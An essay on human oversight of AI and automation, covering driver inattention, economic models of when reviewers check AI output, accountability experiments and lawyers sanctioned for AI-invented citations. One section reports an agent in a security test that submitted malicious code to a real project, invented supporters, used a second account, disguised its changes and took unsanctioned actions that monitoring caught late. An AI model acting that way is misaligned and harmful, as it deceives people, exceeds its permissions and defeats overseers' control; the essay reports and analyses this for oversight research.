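### Drivers using partial automation

Many new cars can steer and keep their distance from the car in front while the driver supervises. In naturalistic studies, researchers put cameras in such cars and record people on ordinary journeys. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave volunteers cars with different levels of automation. At first, drivers were about as attentive with the automation as without it. After a month, those whose cars could both steer and control their speed were more than twice as likely as at the start to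 show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

Only ten people drove that car, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a simulator study lasting one afternoon would have covered only the period when the drivers were still careful.

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a larger study, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Fridman and colleagues analysed nearly 19,000 occasions on which Tesla owners had stopped using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed. Many of these involved a tricky situation, such as the car drifting towards the edge of its lane, and the researchers found that the driver had always responded in time. They suggested that owners had learned where Autopilot struggled and paid attention accordingly. This is plausible, because drivers who often have to intervene get regular practice and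 reminders to stay alert. If so, drivers might become less attentive as the system improves.

But the study began with occasions when drivers took over, and drivers who don't notice a problem don't take over. These lapses may leave no trace in the data, because the car or another driver usually corrects the problem before it causes harm. The fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018 shows how serious the consequences of inattention can be, but one crash is not enough to estimate how often drivers stop watching.

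Both studies may be right. Drivers can look away more and still handle nearly every problem, because few problems arise while they are looking away. The safety of a driver who glances at her phone depends on whether she looks up in time, and the records so far contain too few serious failures to measure that well.

### A malicious change that people stopped

In July 2026, human review stopped an AI agent from adding malicious code to a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given several agents a difficult hacking exercise, deliberately allowing them internet access and switching off filters that normally prevent misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, submitted the code to a public project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer,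 who decides what goes into the project, refused.

An outsider, Texas student Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent argued with him, changed the code to hide what it had done and used a second account to support its case. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his judgement. He then ran the code on an isolated system, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

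Demir and the maintainer had several advantages over a payments reviewer. They were judging one proposed change instead of thousands, and could take their time. They could read the code itself instead of relying on the agent's description. Most importantly, Demir could test what the code did. Without that test, the agent's fake supporters might have talked him out of a correct conclusion, much as people in the experiment with unreliable AI assistance abandoned their own first choices after bad advice. The maintainer also had to decide whether to accept the change, so the task was much more like a release decision than watching a process run.

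Nobody at the institute was watching the agents closely enough to stop them. The activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, people had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They later reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

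AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but it describes the margin between failure and success as "narrow" in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It now plans to monitor such tests as they run and to be able to block actions that go too far. It is also auditing its earlier tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

### Errors that look like approvals

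The institute needs that audit because an error that nobody notices is not recorded as one. Records show well what large numbers of people do, such as how often they approve, how long they take and when they override a computer. To find out what they missed, someone has to judge the cases again. The nurse researchers in Drew's study did this for thousands of heart-rhythm alarms to find out which were false. But rechecking alarms cannot reveal an emergency for which no alarm sounded.

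In the payments office, a manager could take a day or two each month to recheck the hundred or so payments that the reviewer stops. But most of the wrong payments are among the thousands she approves, and they look the same in the log as the correct ones.

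## Economic models of when checking is worth the effort

When people in the workplace records approved almost everything, they may have been careless, or they may have judged correctly that most checks find nothing. Economists start from the second possibility and ask when checking is worth the effort.

Suppose a check costs c. The payment is wrong with probability p, the check finds an existing error with probability h, and finding it avoids a loss of L. On average the check saves p × h × L, so it is worth making if

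p·h·L > c

In the payments office, suppose a check takes one minute of a reviewer who costs the firm $60 an hour, so c is $1. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of errors (h = 0.8) and that each uncaught error loses $500 (L). At the agent's error rate of 1 in 1,000, a check costs $1 and saves $0.40 on average, so it isn't worth doing. Checking all 10,000 payments would cost $10,000 a month and prevent eight errors worth $4,000. If the agent made one error in 100, each check would save $4 on average, and the same $10,000 would prevent $40,000 of losses. Checking breaks even at one error in 400.

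A value of 0.8 for h is generous, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 14% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a check would save $0.07 with the better agent and $0.70 with the worse one, so it would fail the test for both. False alarms would add about $0.10 to the average cost of a check if the reviewer wrongly stopped 1% of good payments and each took $10 of staff time to sort out.

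The firm can also change what it checks and how. When 1 in 1,000 payments is wrong, a check pays for itself only if the loss would be more than $1,250, so the firm could check only large payments. It could also make checks quicker, since a check that took less than 24 seconds would pay for itself even if the loss were $500. Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher at the Wharton School, recommends this in *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Or the firm could find out which payments tend to be wrong and check only those. If all ten wrong payments were among the 1,000 that went to new bank details, checking those 1,000 would cost $1,000 and prevent $4,000 in losses.

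The rule is based on average losses, so it understates the case for checking when a single error could ruin the firm. It also ignores what people learn from checking. An office that stops checking because errors are rare may not notice when they become common.

### When the checker bears little of the loss

The person who checks the work is usually not the one who loses money when an error gets through. Suppose the reviewer bears the full $1 of effort for each check but only a tenth of the loss from a missed error, perhaps through a smaller annual bonus. If one output in 100 has an error, a check is worth $0.40 to her and $4 to the firm, so she skips it even though the firm would want it done. As the agent improves, she stops checking once the error rate falls below 1 in 40, while the firm would want her to continue until it falls below 1 in 400.

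When fewer than 1 in 400 payments are wrong, the firm and the reviewer agree again, because the check isn't worth making for either of them. At 1 in 1,000, a reviewer who approves $500 payments without checking them is doing what the firm should want. The conflict returns if a wrong payment costs $5,000, because a check at 1 in 1,000 then saves the firm $4 but still saves the reviewer only $0.40.

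The firm could offer her a bonus for each error she finds. She would earn it on a fraction p·h of her checks, so the bonus must be at least c/(p·h) to make the effort worthwhile. For an effort of $1 per check, that minimum is $1,250 at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and $12,500 at 1 in 10,000.

The firm would rarely pay these sums, so the bonus would cost it an average of $1 per check at either error rate, exactly what the effort costs the reviewer. But at 1 error in 10,000, she would earn nothing in about 45% of months, however carefully she worked, and someone who relies on that income would want extra money for taking the risk. A reward of $12,500 per error also gives her a reason to arrange errors with a supplier.

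### The human–AI contracting paradox

Many firms instead tie pay to the accuracy of the finished work, and then the cost of getting people to check does rise sharply as the AI improves. Cachon and his Wharton colleague Hamsa Bastani call this the human–AI contracting paradox. In their model, a firm hires a reviewer to check an AI's output but cannot see how much effort she makes. If the AI is good, she can pass its output on without looking and nearly always be right. Yin, Su and Li (2026) explain in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the pay needed to stop her doing this grows in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate.

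In the payments office, checking raises the chance that a payment is right from 99.9% to 99.98%. To make that 0.08-point increase worth $1 to the reviewer, the firm would have to pay her $1,250 for every correct payment. Almost all payments are correct even without checking, so this would cost about $12.5 million a month. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, the cost would rise to about $125 million a month.

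These figures assume, as Yin and colleagues do, that pay is never negative, so the firm can reward the reviewer but not fine her. If it could fine her $1,250 for each wrong payment she let through, she would expect to lose $1.25 per payment without checking and $0.25 with checking. That is the same $1 difference, at far lower cost to the firm. The US government's certifying officers face roughly this arrangement, because they owe the money when a payment is wrong. But an officer who owes only the $500 that was lost gains just $0.40 from a check, so even full liability would not make a rational officer check when 1 in 1,000 payments is wrong.

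Yin and colleagues prove two versions of the result. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the employee doesn't mind risk, expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/p. If the firm can use any scheme that rewards accuracy, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, pay must still grow without limit as errors disappear. Spot checks don't help because nearly all the payments the firm checks are correct too.

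The second result is weaker than it sounds because it sets a minimum cost, which grows with the logarithm of 1/p. For an employee who doesn't mind risk, making errors ten times rarer, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, raises this minimum by only a third. The true cost may be higher, but the proof doesn't rule out a scheme that would stay affordable at realistic error rates. Neither result applies to a bonus for errors found, since that depends on what the AI got wrong as well as on whether the final answer was right.

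The difficulty is older than AI. *Contracting for Infrequent Restoration and Recovery of Mission-Critical Systems* deals with suppliers who repair vital equipment and are paid according to how long it stays running. Because breakdowns are rare, the suppliers' staff and parts sit idle most of the time, which makes readiness expensive. A seemingly harmless choice of performance measure can also lead suppliers to behave in unexpected ways.

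Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three options for a rational firm that cannot afford to motivate its reviewers: delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. For the payments office, relying on the AI looks sensible because ten unchecked errors cost $5,000 a month, half the cost of checking.

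Choosing a worse AI makes sense only within narrow limits. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, one in five still gets through. A checked agent therefore lets through fewer errors than a better unchecked one only if it makes less than five times as many errors. Bastani and Cachon suggest a more promising approach, using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. People can then concentrate on the tasks it does badly, as the office did when it checked only new bank details.

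### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that firms reward careful work by planting errors, instead of relying on the AI's own mistakes. In a small random share of tasks, the firm already knows the right answer and deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong AI output. It pays her a bonus for each planted error she corrects. She has to decide how carefully to check before she knows which tasks contain planted errors, so she has a reason to check them all.

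Suppose the payments office plants errors in 2% of its payments, or 200 a month. The bonus then has to be $1 / (0.02 × 0.8), or $62.50. This calculation does not include the agent's error rate, so the bonus stays the same even if the agent improves. A careful reviewer would catch 160 planted errors a month and earn $10,000.

That $10,000 is what her effort costs, so the scheme lets the firm buy careful checking at roughly its real price, which accuracy pay could not do. But the checking still isn't worth buying if the error rate is 1 in 1,000 and each error loses $500. The firm would spend $10,000 to prevent $4,000 of losses, and it would also have to create the planted errors and stop the 40 she missed from going out. If each error lost $5,000, the same checking would prevent $40,000 of losses.

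The scheme also needs planted errors that look real. The firm can create many errors easily by altering the AI's output, but some may be mistakes the AI would never make. It can instead reuse past mistakes that people corrected. These look natural, but a very reliable AI provides few of them, and they include only the kinds of errors that people already catch. Like the students who searched for planted letters, a reviewer might improve mainly at finding the kinds of errors that are planted.

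Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on existing data from a survey after the 2020 US election and from a study of proteins. For equally precise estimates of quantities such as approval of a candidate's message, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. The tests used a formula in place of real reviewers. It assumes that the errors caught rise in proportion to effort, and that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The savings therefore show that the method works if real reviewers behave as the formula assumes.

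### Workers who can choose whether to use the AI

Unlike the payments reviewer, many employees can decide whether to give work to an AI. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. She and her employer both want the task done correctly, but they differ in how much they value success and failure, and the employer does not control how she works.

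Her decision to check follows almost the same rule as before. The benefit of checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that she notices, times what correcting the error is worth to her. That last amount is smaller than L because redoing the task takes effort and she may get it wrong too.

The main result is that small differences between workers, or small improvements in the AI, can change behaviour abruptly. This is because, for any given level of checking, a worker gains or loses the same amount from each task she delegates, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too.

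A small improvement in an AI can reduce the share of tasks done correctly, as in this example, whose numbers come mostly from the paper's own illustration. A worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, at an effort worth 1.3 units, and success is worth 14 units more to her than failure. An AI gets 65% right. Delegating would lose her 1.4 units through fewer successes and save 1.3 in effort, so she keeps working by hand. If the AI improves to 66%, delegating loses her only 1.26 units, so she delegates everything. If she is poor at spotting errors, she doesn't check the AI's work, and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 66%.

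A colleague who is much better at spotting errors would also delegate, but would check and get about 81% right. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI can widen the gap between good and poor checkers even when nobody is lazy, biased or mistaken about the technology.

The model assumes that a worker knows how accurate the AI is and how good she is at catching its mistakes. The misplaced confidence of the programmers in the silent-defect experiment suggests that many real workers do not know how good they are at catching mistakes. Huang and colleagues say that their main results hold even if workers misjudge the AI, tasks vary in difficulty, or workers redo only part of a task. They have not shown that real workers switch as sharply as the model predicts.

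### Falling costs of automation and stubborn costs of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the comparison between the cost and value of checking to a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. They give every task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

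cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. A firm verifies the work if this cost is below what it is willing to spend on safety, which plays the same part as p·h·L in the simple rule.

The delay t can range from milliseconds, for a programming tool to report an error, to years, for a venture capital investment to fail. Experience effectively shortens the delay, because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But someone who approves an investment after an afternoon's work still has to answer for it years later, and Catalini and colleagues count that whole period of exposure as part of the cost.

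Tasks fall into four groups, depending on what they cost to automate and to verify. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify are safe to hand over. People go on doing tasks that are expensive to automate but affordable to verify. A third group is too expensive both to automate and to verify. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and this group grows as computing gets cheaper, because nothing in the formula for verification cost falls with the cost of computing.

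Firms may still deploy AI in the dangerous group because, much like an employee who skips checks, they keep the savings but bear only part of the loss when something goes wrong. Customers or the public bear the rest. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour liability rules that make firms bear more of the loss, which would make them willing to spend more on verification.

Verification could become more expensive. In the model, people gain experience by doing the work and lose it over time. If automation halves the amount of practice, experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fall is consistent with the idea, but nobody yet knows how good those workers would have become at verifying.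 Experts also speed up their own replacement, since each correction they make can become training data for the next AI. As a remedy, Catalini and colleagues propose paying people to practise in realistic simulations.

If almost anyone can produce work cheaply, clients will pay more for someone who can guarantee it. Catalini and colleagues expect profits to move to firms that can underwrite the results by promising to pay if the work turns out to be wrong. Catalini calls this "liability as a service" in an interview with Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. The best experts may then gather in a few firms with enough capital to make such promises. This is a forecast, and the model contains no data on where profits have gone.

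### If AI also does the checking

In Catalini and colleagues' model, verification stays expensive because the formulas assume that computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of verification. If AI can check AI, computing power should lower both. They accept this and add a version in which the cost of verification also falls towards zero as computing power grows.

In one economic model, using an AI as a cheap check on a similar AI is worth much less than it appears. The two may share blind spots, so a plausible mistake can get past both, and the firm becomes more confident without becoming safer. The model includes this as a penalty that makes the AI's work drift away from what people want much faster. The penalty is assumed to be large, and its size is not estimated.

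They also reclassify verification as ordinary execution once an automatic test can do it. Human verification is then by definition the part that nobody has automated, so it would look hard to automate however much checking AI took over. They do recognise that some work, such as protein structures and mathematical proofs, is easy to check without understanding how the AI produced it.

The simple rule suggests that an AI check can be worth running even if it shares many of the agent's blind spots. Suppose a check costs one cent and finds half the errors. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $500 per error, it saves an average of 25 cents each time it runs. If shared blind spots meant it found only one error in twenty, it would still save 2.5 cents, more than it costs. But passing the check would not prove that the work is right, because the check may miss the same errors as the agent.

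A useful AI check also makes a later human check less valuable. If the AI check removes half the errors, a human check that was worth $0.40 is worth $0.20. It is worth even less if the remaining errors are also hard for people to catch, as they apparently were in Anthropic's experiment.

There is some evidence that AI could find errors with less effort. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. An independent checker would have needed little insight to notice the problem.

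But an AI model did the annotation, and it worked backwards from runs it knew had failed. A checker that didn't know the outcome would also have to recognise the many runs in which nothing is wrong. Wang and colleagues do not measure how many false alarms such a checker would raise.

### An underwriter who does not look

When verification is expensive, a firm may be able to underwrite its work instead, paying for errors rather than finding them. Clients can also learn something about the firm from its promise to pay. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) models firms that use AI and differ in how well their staff catch its mistakes. Clients cannot see this skill, but a skilled firm can promise compensation more cheaply because it expects to pay less often.

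Suppose the AI is wrong in one job in 100, and two firms each promise clients $1,000 for any mistake that reaches them. The promise costs an average of $2 a job for a firm whose staff catch 80% of mistakes and $8 for one whose staff catch 20%. If an insurer takes over both promises and charges each firm $5 a job, the more skilled firm loses its advantage, and clients can no longer tell from the promise which firm is better. The advantage returns if the insurer audits the firms and charges each according to how many mistakes its staff miss.

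Bauer proves more precisely that a given promise separates skilled firms from unskilled ones only for jobs within a certain range of value. The width of that range depends on the firm's own capital plus the insurer's, but the insurer's capital counts only to the extent that the insurer audits. Too much auditing can make the promise pointless, because if the audit results leak, clients can use them to judge the firm instead.

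This qualifies the prediction that value will move to those who can underwrite. A firm needs only money to compensate clients for errors, but somebody still has to examine how it works to show that it makes fewer of them, though through occasional audits instead of checks on each job.

### Proofs and measurements

A proof about incentives shows what a rational person would do under stated conditions. To test the contracting paradox directly, researchers would have to vary both the AI's error rate and the reviewers' pay, then measure how carefully people checked. Yin and colleagues represented reviewers with formulas, and formulas cannot provide that evidence.

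Dell'Acqua, who also built a formal model of this tension, and Agarwal and colleagues both found in experiments that people make less effort when they expect the AI to be right. This supports the first step of the argument. The second step, that the lost effort leads to many more errors, has much weaker support, because accuracy changed little in either experiment.

People can also do badly with an AI for reasons unrelated to effort. According to Wharton, the economist Alex Moehring and his collaborators gave hundreds of professional radiologists an AI tool that outperformed about three quarters of them. On average, the radiologists did no better with it than without it. They gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that it often used the same information they did. A bonus for accuracy would not teach them how to combine the AI's judgment with their own. Moehring suggests that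 a slightly weaker AI using information the radiologist does not have might help more.

Most of these models also assume that people choose how much attention to give. Better pay may change the behaviour of a reviewer who has chosen not to look, but it may not help one whose mind wanders against her will or who can't recognise the error. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside because in both, reviewers let more errors through when errors are rare.

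Finally, the models usually assume that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. In practice she may have to estimate it from the errors she catches. If she catches 14% of them, an agent that is wrong once in 1,000 payments will seem to be wrong about once in 7,000, and checking will seem even less worthwhile than it is.

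## Studies of whether accountability makes people check more

In the economic models, a reviewer checks more carefully when a missed error costs her more. Psychologists have mostly tested a milder form of accountability, in which people lose no money but expect to explain their decisions to somebody. If that expectation is enough to make people check, an organisation can create it at almost no cost.

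### Answering for accuracy in a simulator

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reused the simulated flight task in which students had trusted an imperfect automated aid. They warned one group of students beforehand that they would have to justify their overall performance. Other groups had to justify either the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or how well they kept a marker on its target, and a last group did not have to justify anything. Students who had to answer for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer of the events that the aid failed to report and followed less of its bad advice. Answering for speed or tracking did not have this effect, so a payments office that only asks its reviewer to explain why the queue is long should not expect more careful checking.

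There was plenty of room for improvement, because students in the earlier experiment had made many errors of both kinds. They did so even though the researchers had taught them that they were primarily responsible for every decision, as Skitka notes in *Automation*, her report to NASA. (The aid still helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, against 84 for those without it.)

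So telling people that they are responsible does not seem to be enough. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system, had a similar result. People checked more when the researchers warned them that the system could make mistakes, but not when they reminded them that the decision was their responsibility. The accountable students in the 2000 study knew that they were responsible and also that somebody would ask them about it.

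Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published experiment on accountability in people supervising automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students picked out enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. This would be expected if the accountable students were checking the aid, but the result does not show that directly.

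In the earlier research, an experimenter posing as an authority figure was present throughout, which few workplaces could copy. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a game with an automated partner and no authority figure in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in their scores, but those expecting an interview did not rate themselves reliably better prepared to justify their actions. Most of these experiments were short, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

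### Pilots who felt accountable

The researchers had less success with professionals. In the 1998 simulator study of 25 airline pilots, the instruction to justify their performance made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the instruction had no effect. If half of the pilots received it, the study had about a two in three chance of detecting an improvement of one standard deviation, and about a one in five chance of detecting an improvement half that size.

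Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that a difference did appear when they instead grouped pilots by how accountable the pilots said they felt. Those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern in students.

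These results don't show that organisations should cultivate a sense of accountability instead of imposing a duty to explain, because nobody assigned the pilots to feel accountable. A conscientious pilot probably feels more accountable and also checks more, and might do both whatever his airline told him. Pilots who knew they had checked carefully may also have found it easier to say that they felt accountable.

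The instruction may also have added little to the accountability the pilots already had. An airline pilot can lose his licence or his life through a mistake, so an interview with a researcher is a small extra worry, whereas a student in a flight game has nothing else at stake. If that explains the difference between the two studies, accountability should most help people who have so far had none, such as the contractor on the night shift who never hears about the month's losses.

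### Who asks, and when

Accountability can also make people's thinking worse. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in the 1980s, people who knew the views of the person they would answer to tended to move towards those views without thinking more carefully. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, people who did not know the other person's views kept their own position but thought about it in more complex ways, anticipating objections a critic might raise.

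In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research and identified the conditions under which accountability encourages self-critical thinking. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the views of the person who will question them. That person must care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. These conditions are demanding, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

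The timing of accountability matters because people who have already made a decision tend to defend it. Psych Safety describes experiments by Barry Staw in which people who had to account for a decision that had turned out badly committed further to the failing course. This was most common among people with little job security who faced a sceptical board. A payments reviewer who learns in March that she must explain her February approvals is in much the same position.

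Most employees also know what their boss wants to hear. In *Effects of Rater Accountability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students rated other people's performance. Accountability made their ratings more accurate, but also pulled them towards a preference the students knew about. The Polish job centres had an extreme version of this problem, because counsellors never had to explain themselves if they agreed with the software.

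A small group of researchers produced the evidence behind these conclusions. According to Hall (2015), a 1998 review found fewer than 50 references to accountability in the management and psychology literature, about half of them by five researchers and their colleagues.

### Answering for the method or for the result

An organisation can ask people to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or judge them on how it turned out (outcome accountability). The traditional advice is to prefer process accountability, because people who fear a bad result may become anxious and cling to past choices.

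*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) tested this advice in three experiments in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information counted separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depended on another. Comparing the payee on an invoice with the payee on the contract is a simple task, whereas a checker faces a complex one when a new bank account is suspicious only because the supplier has also changed its contact details.

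A ten-month forecasting tournament produced the opposite result. The organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their reasoning, for their accuracy, for both or for neither. The accountable forecasters did better than the others, but those who answered for accuracy beat those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Answering for reasoning did help people share their knowledge more effectively. Answering for accuracy probably improved the forecasts because people kept finding out whether they had been right.

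A payments reviewer seldom learns of an error they missed. Suppose ten reviewers split 10,000 payments a month equally, and each reviewer's 1,000 payments include one wrong payment on average. Even if every missed error came to light, a reviewer who catches only 14% of errors would have no known misses in 42% of months, compared with 82% of months for a reviewer who catches 80%. If only half of the missed errors came to light, the figures would be 65% and 90%. A manager who judged reviewers on a single month's results would therefore mostly be rewarding luck.

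Process accountability is more practical when errors are rare, because a manager can also learn how the reviewer works from correct payments. Her manager could pick 20 approved payments at random each month and ask her to show how she matched each one to its order. If she had skipped the matching for one payment in ten, he would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that she skipped.

She may learn to produce the paperwork without doing the thinking, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy down readings without noticing them. Planted errors partly solve this, because they give the office enough known mistakes to judge both her reasoning and her results. The forecasters who answered for both reasoning and accuracy were more accurate than those who answered for reasoning alone, which gives some support for judging both.

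### Paying people to think for themselves

Few experiments have yet varied accountability itself in decisions made with modern AI. The nearest recent work varies pay. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong, and working it out costs her λ in effort. If P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the human are right, she does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

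P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose she would be right 90% of the time on her own, a right answer earns her $4, a wrong one costs her $6, and the effort costs her $1. She should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time, even if it is less accurate than she is. If her employer raises the penalty to $96, this threshold rises to 89%. Accountability can work like a larger β, narrowing the gap between the threshold and her own accuracy. The gap never closes as long as thinking takes some effort.

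The formula also implies that no penalty, however large, gives a person a reason to rely on her own judgment when the AI is more accurate than she is.

Holstein and colleagues then tested a remedy, paying a bonus for correct answers that people worked out themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures and showed them an AI's answer and its confidence. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to classify the picture themselves. A third earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p if they had classified the picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

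Both bonuses made people rely on the AI far less. They accepted its answer for 51% of pictures without a bonus, 13% with the flat bonus and 20% with the targeted one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues call these differences in accuracy highly significant, but their test statistics are about ten times larger than groups of 60 would normally produce from effects so small. By the standard calculation, chance could easily explain both differences. The same is true of their most promising result, a rise from 50% to 57% with the targeted bonus on pictures that people judge better than the AI.

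With the flat bonus, participants also chose to solve a picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they had gamed the bonus for the money. A manager who asks reviewers to demonstrate independent judgement may likewise get only the appearance of it.

### Lawyers who sign what AI wrote

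Lawyers have much more at stake than the participants in these experiments. US lawyers are responsible for the court filings they sign, whatever tool produced them. They know this before they sign, and opposing counsel has the knowledge and motive to find their mistakes. They can usually find out whether a chatbot has invented a case by looking it up. Accountability ought to be about as effective at making people check their work here as it is anywhere.

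The first famous failure was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose a motion in an injury claim and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) says he naively hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. The list held 129 cases around May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 1,455 a year later (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. More than half of the US cases involve people who represented themselves. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023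 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

Most of these lawyers paid little or nothing. Of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer, Vaquill found a payment in 158 (median $3,000) and a professional sanction in 116. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse" and imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course. Some penalties were heavier, with one US case costing $110,204 and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspending two lawyers from practising before it for six months. In November 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reported a ban by the European Court of Human Rights.

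A typical fine gives a busy lawyer little financial reason to check. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of citing an invented case, the court notices half of these, and the fine is $3,000. The expected fine is then $75, which is less than many US lawyers charge for half an hour. Lawyers could also lose clients or their licence, which matters more, but they can more easily imagine that happening to someone else.

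The number of cases depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, what share of those contain invented citations, and what share of the inventions courts catch. Only the second of these shows whether lawyers are checking more, so the rising count alone does not establish that deterrence has failed. If the pace up to October continued, there would be about 2.25 times as many US lawyer cases in 2026 as in 2025. That could happen even if lawyers had halved their rate of invented citations, provided that they filed three times as many AI-assisted documents and courts caught a 50% larger share of the inventions. It could also happen if AI use had not grown and lawyers had become much more careless.

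We can't tell which of these explanations is right because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. A court could learn a lot by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year. To isolate the effect of sanctions, it would also need to compare the results with what lawyers would have done without them.

The cases show that personal accountability can fail even with well-informed people. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had to pay $2,500 over quotations that did not exist. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases.

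That response fits Tetlock's point about people who answer for decisions they have already made. The lawyers in *Mata* at first stood by the invented cases and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up. Courts have begun to encourage lawyers to admit such errors. In two of the 2026 decisions that Vaquill describes, the judges said they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a Delaware case, a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only his two colleagues.

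### When the checker cannot see the error

Accountability seems to work mainly by making people look. In three further studies in her NASA report, Skitka showed people an automated aid's readings beside those of ordinary gauges and told them how reliable each was. They showed no general preference for the aid. She concluded that the students in the flight simulator had followed bad advice because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they had looked and trusted the aid more. People who make that kind of mistake can correct it once they have a reason to look.

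Lerner and Tetlock's review describes a similar limit: accountability reduces errors that come from paying too little attention to the available information, but not errors that people could avoid only with special training. By that distinction, accountability should help a lawyer who has to look up a case, but not a reviewer whose invoice matches a forged order, or the programmers who produced evidence of a defect without recognising it.

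If someone cannot recognise an error, pressure may only make her refuse more payments, most of them good. It can also give her false confidence. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managerial decisions, accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate.

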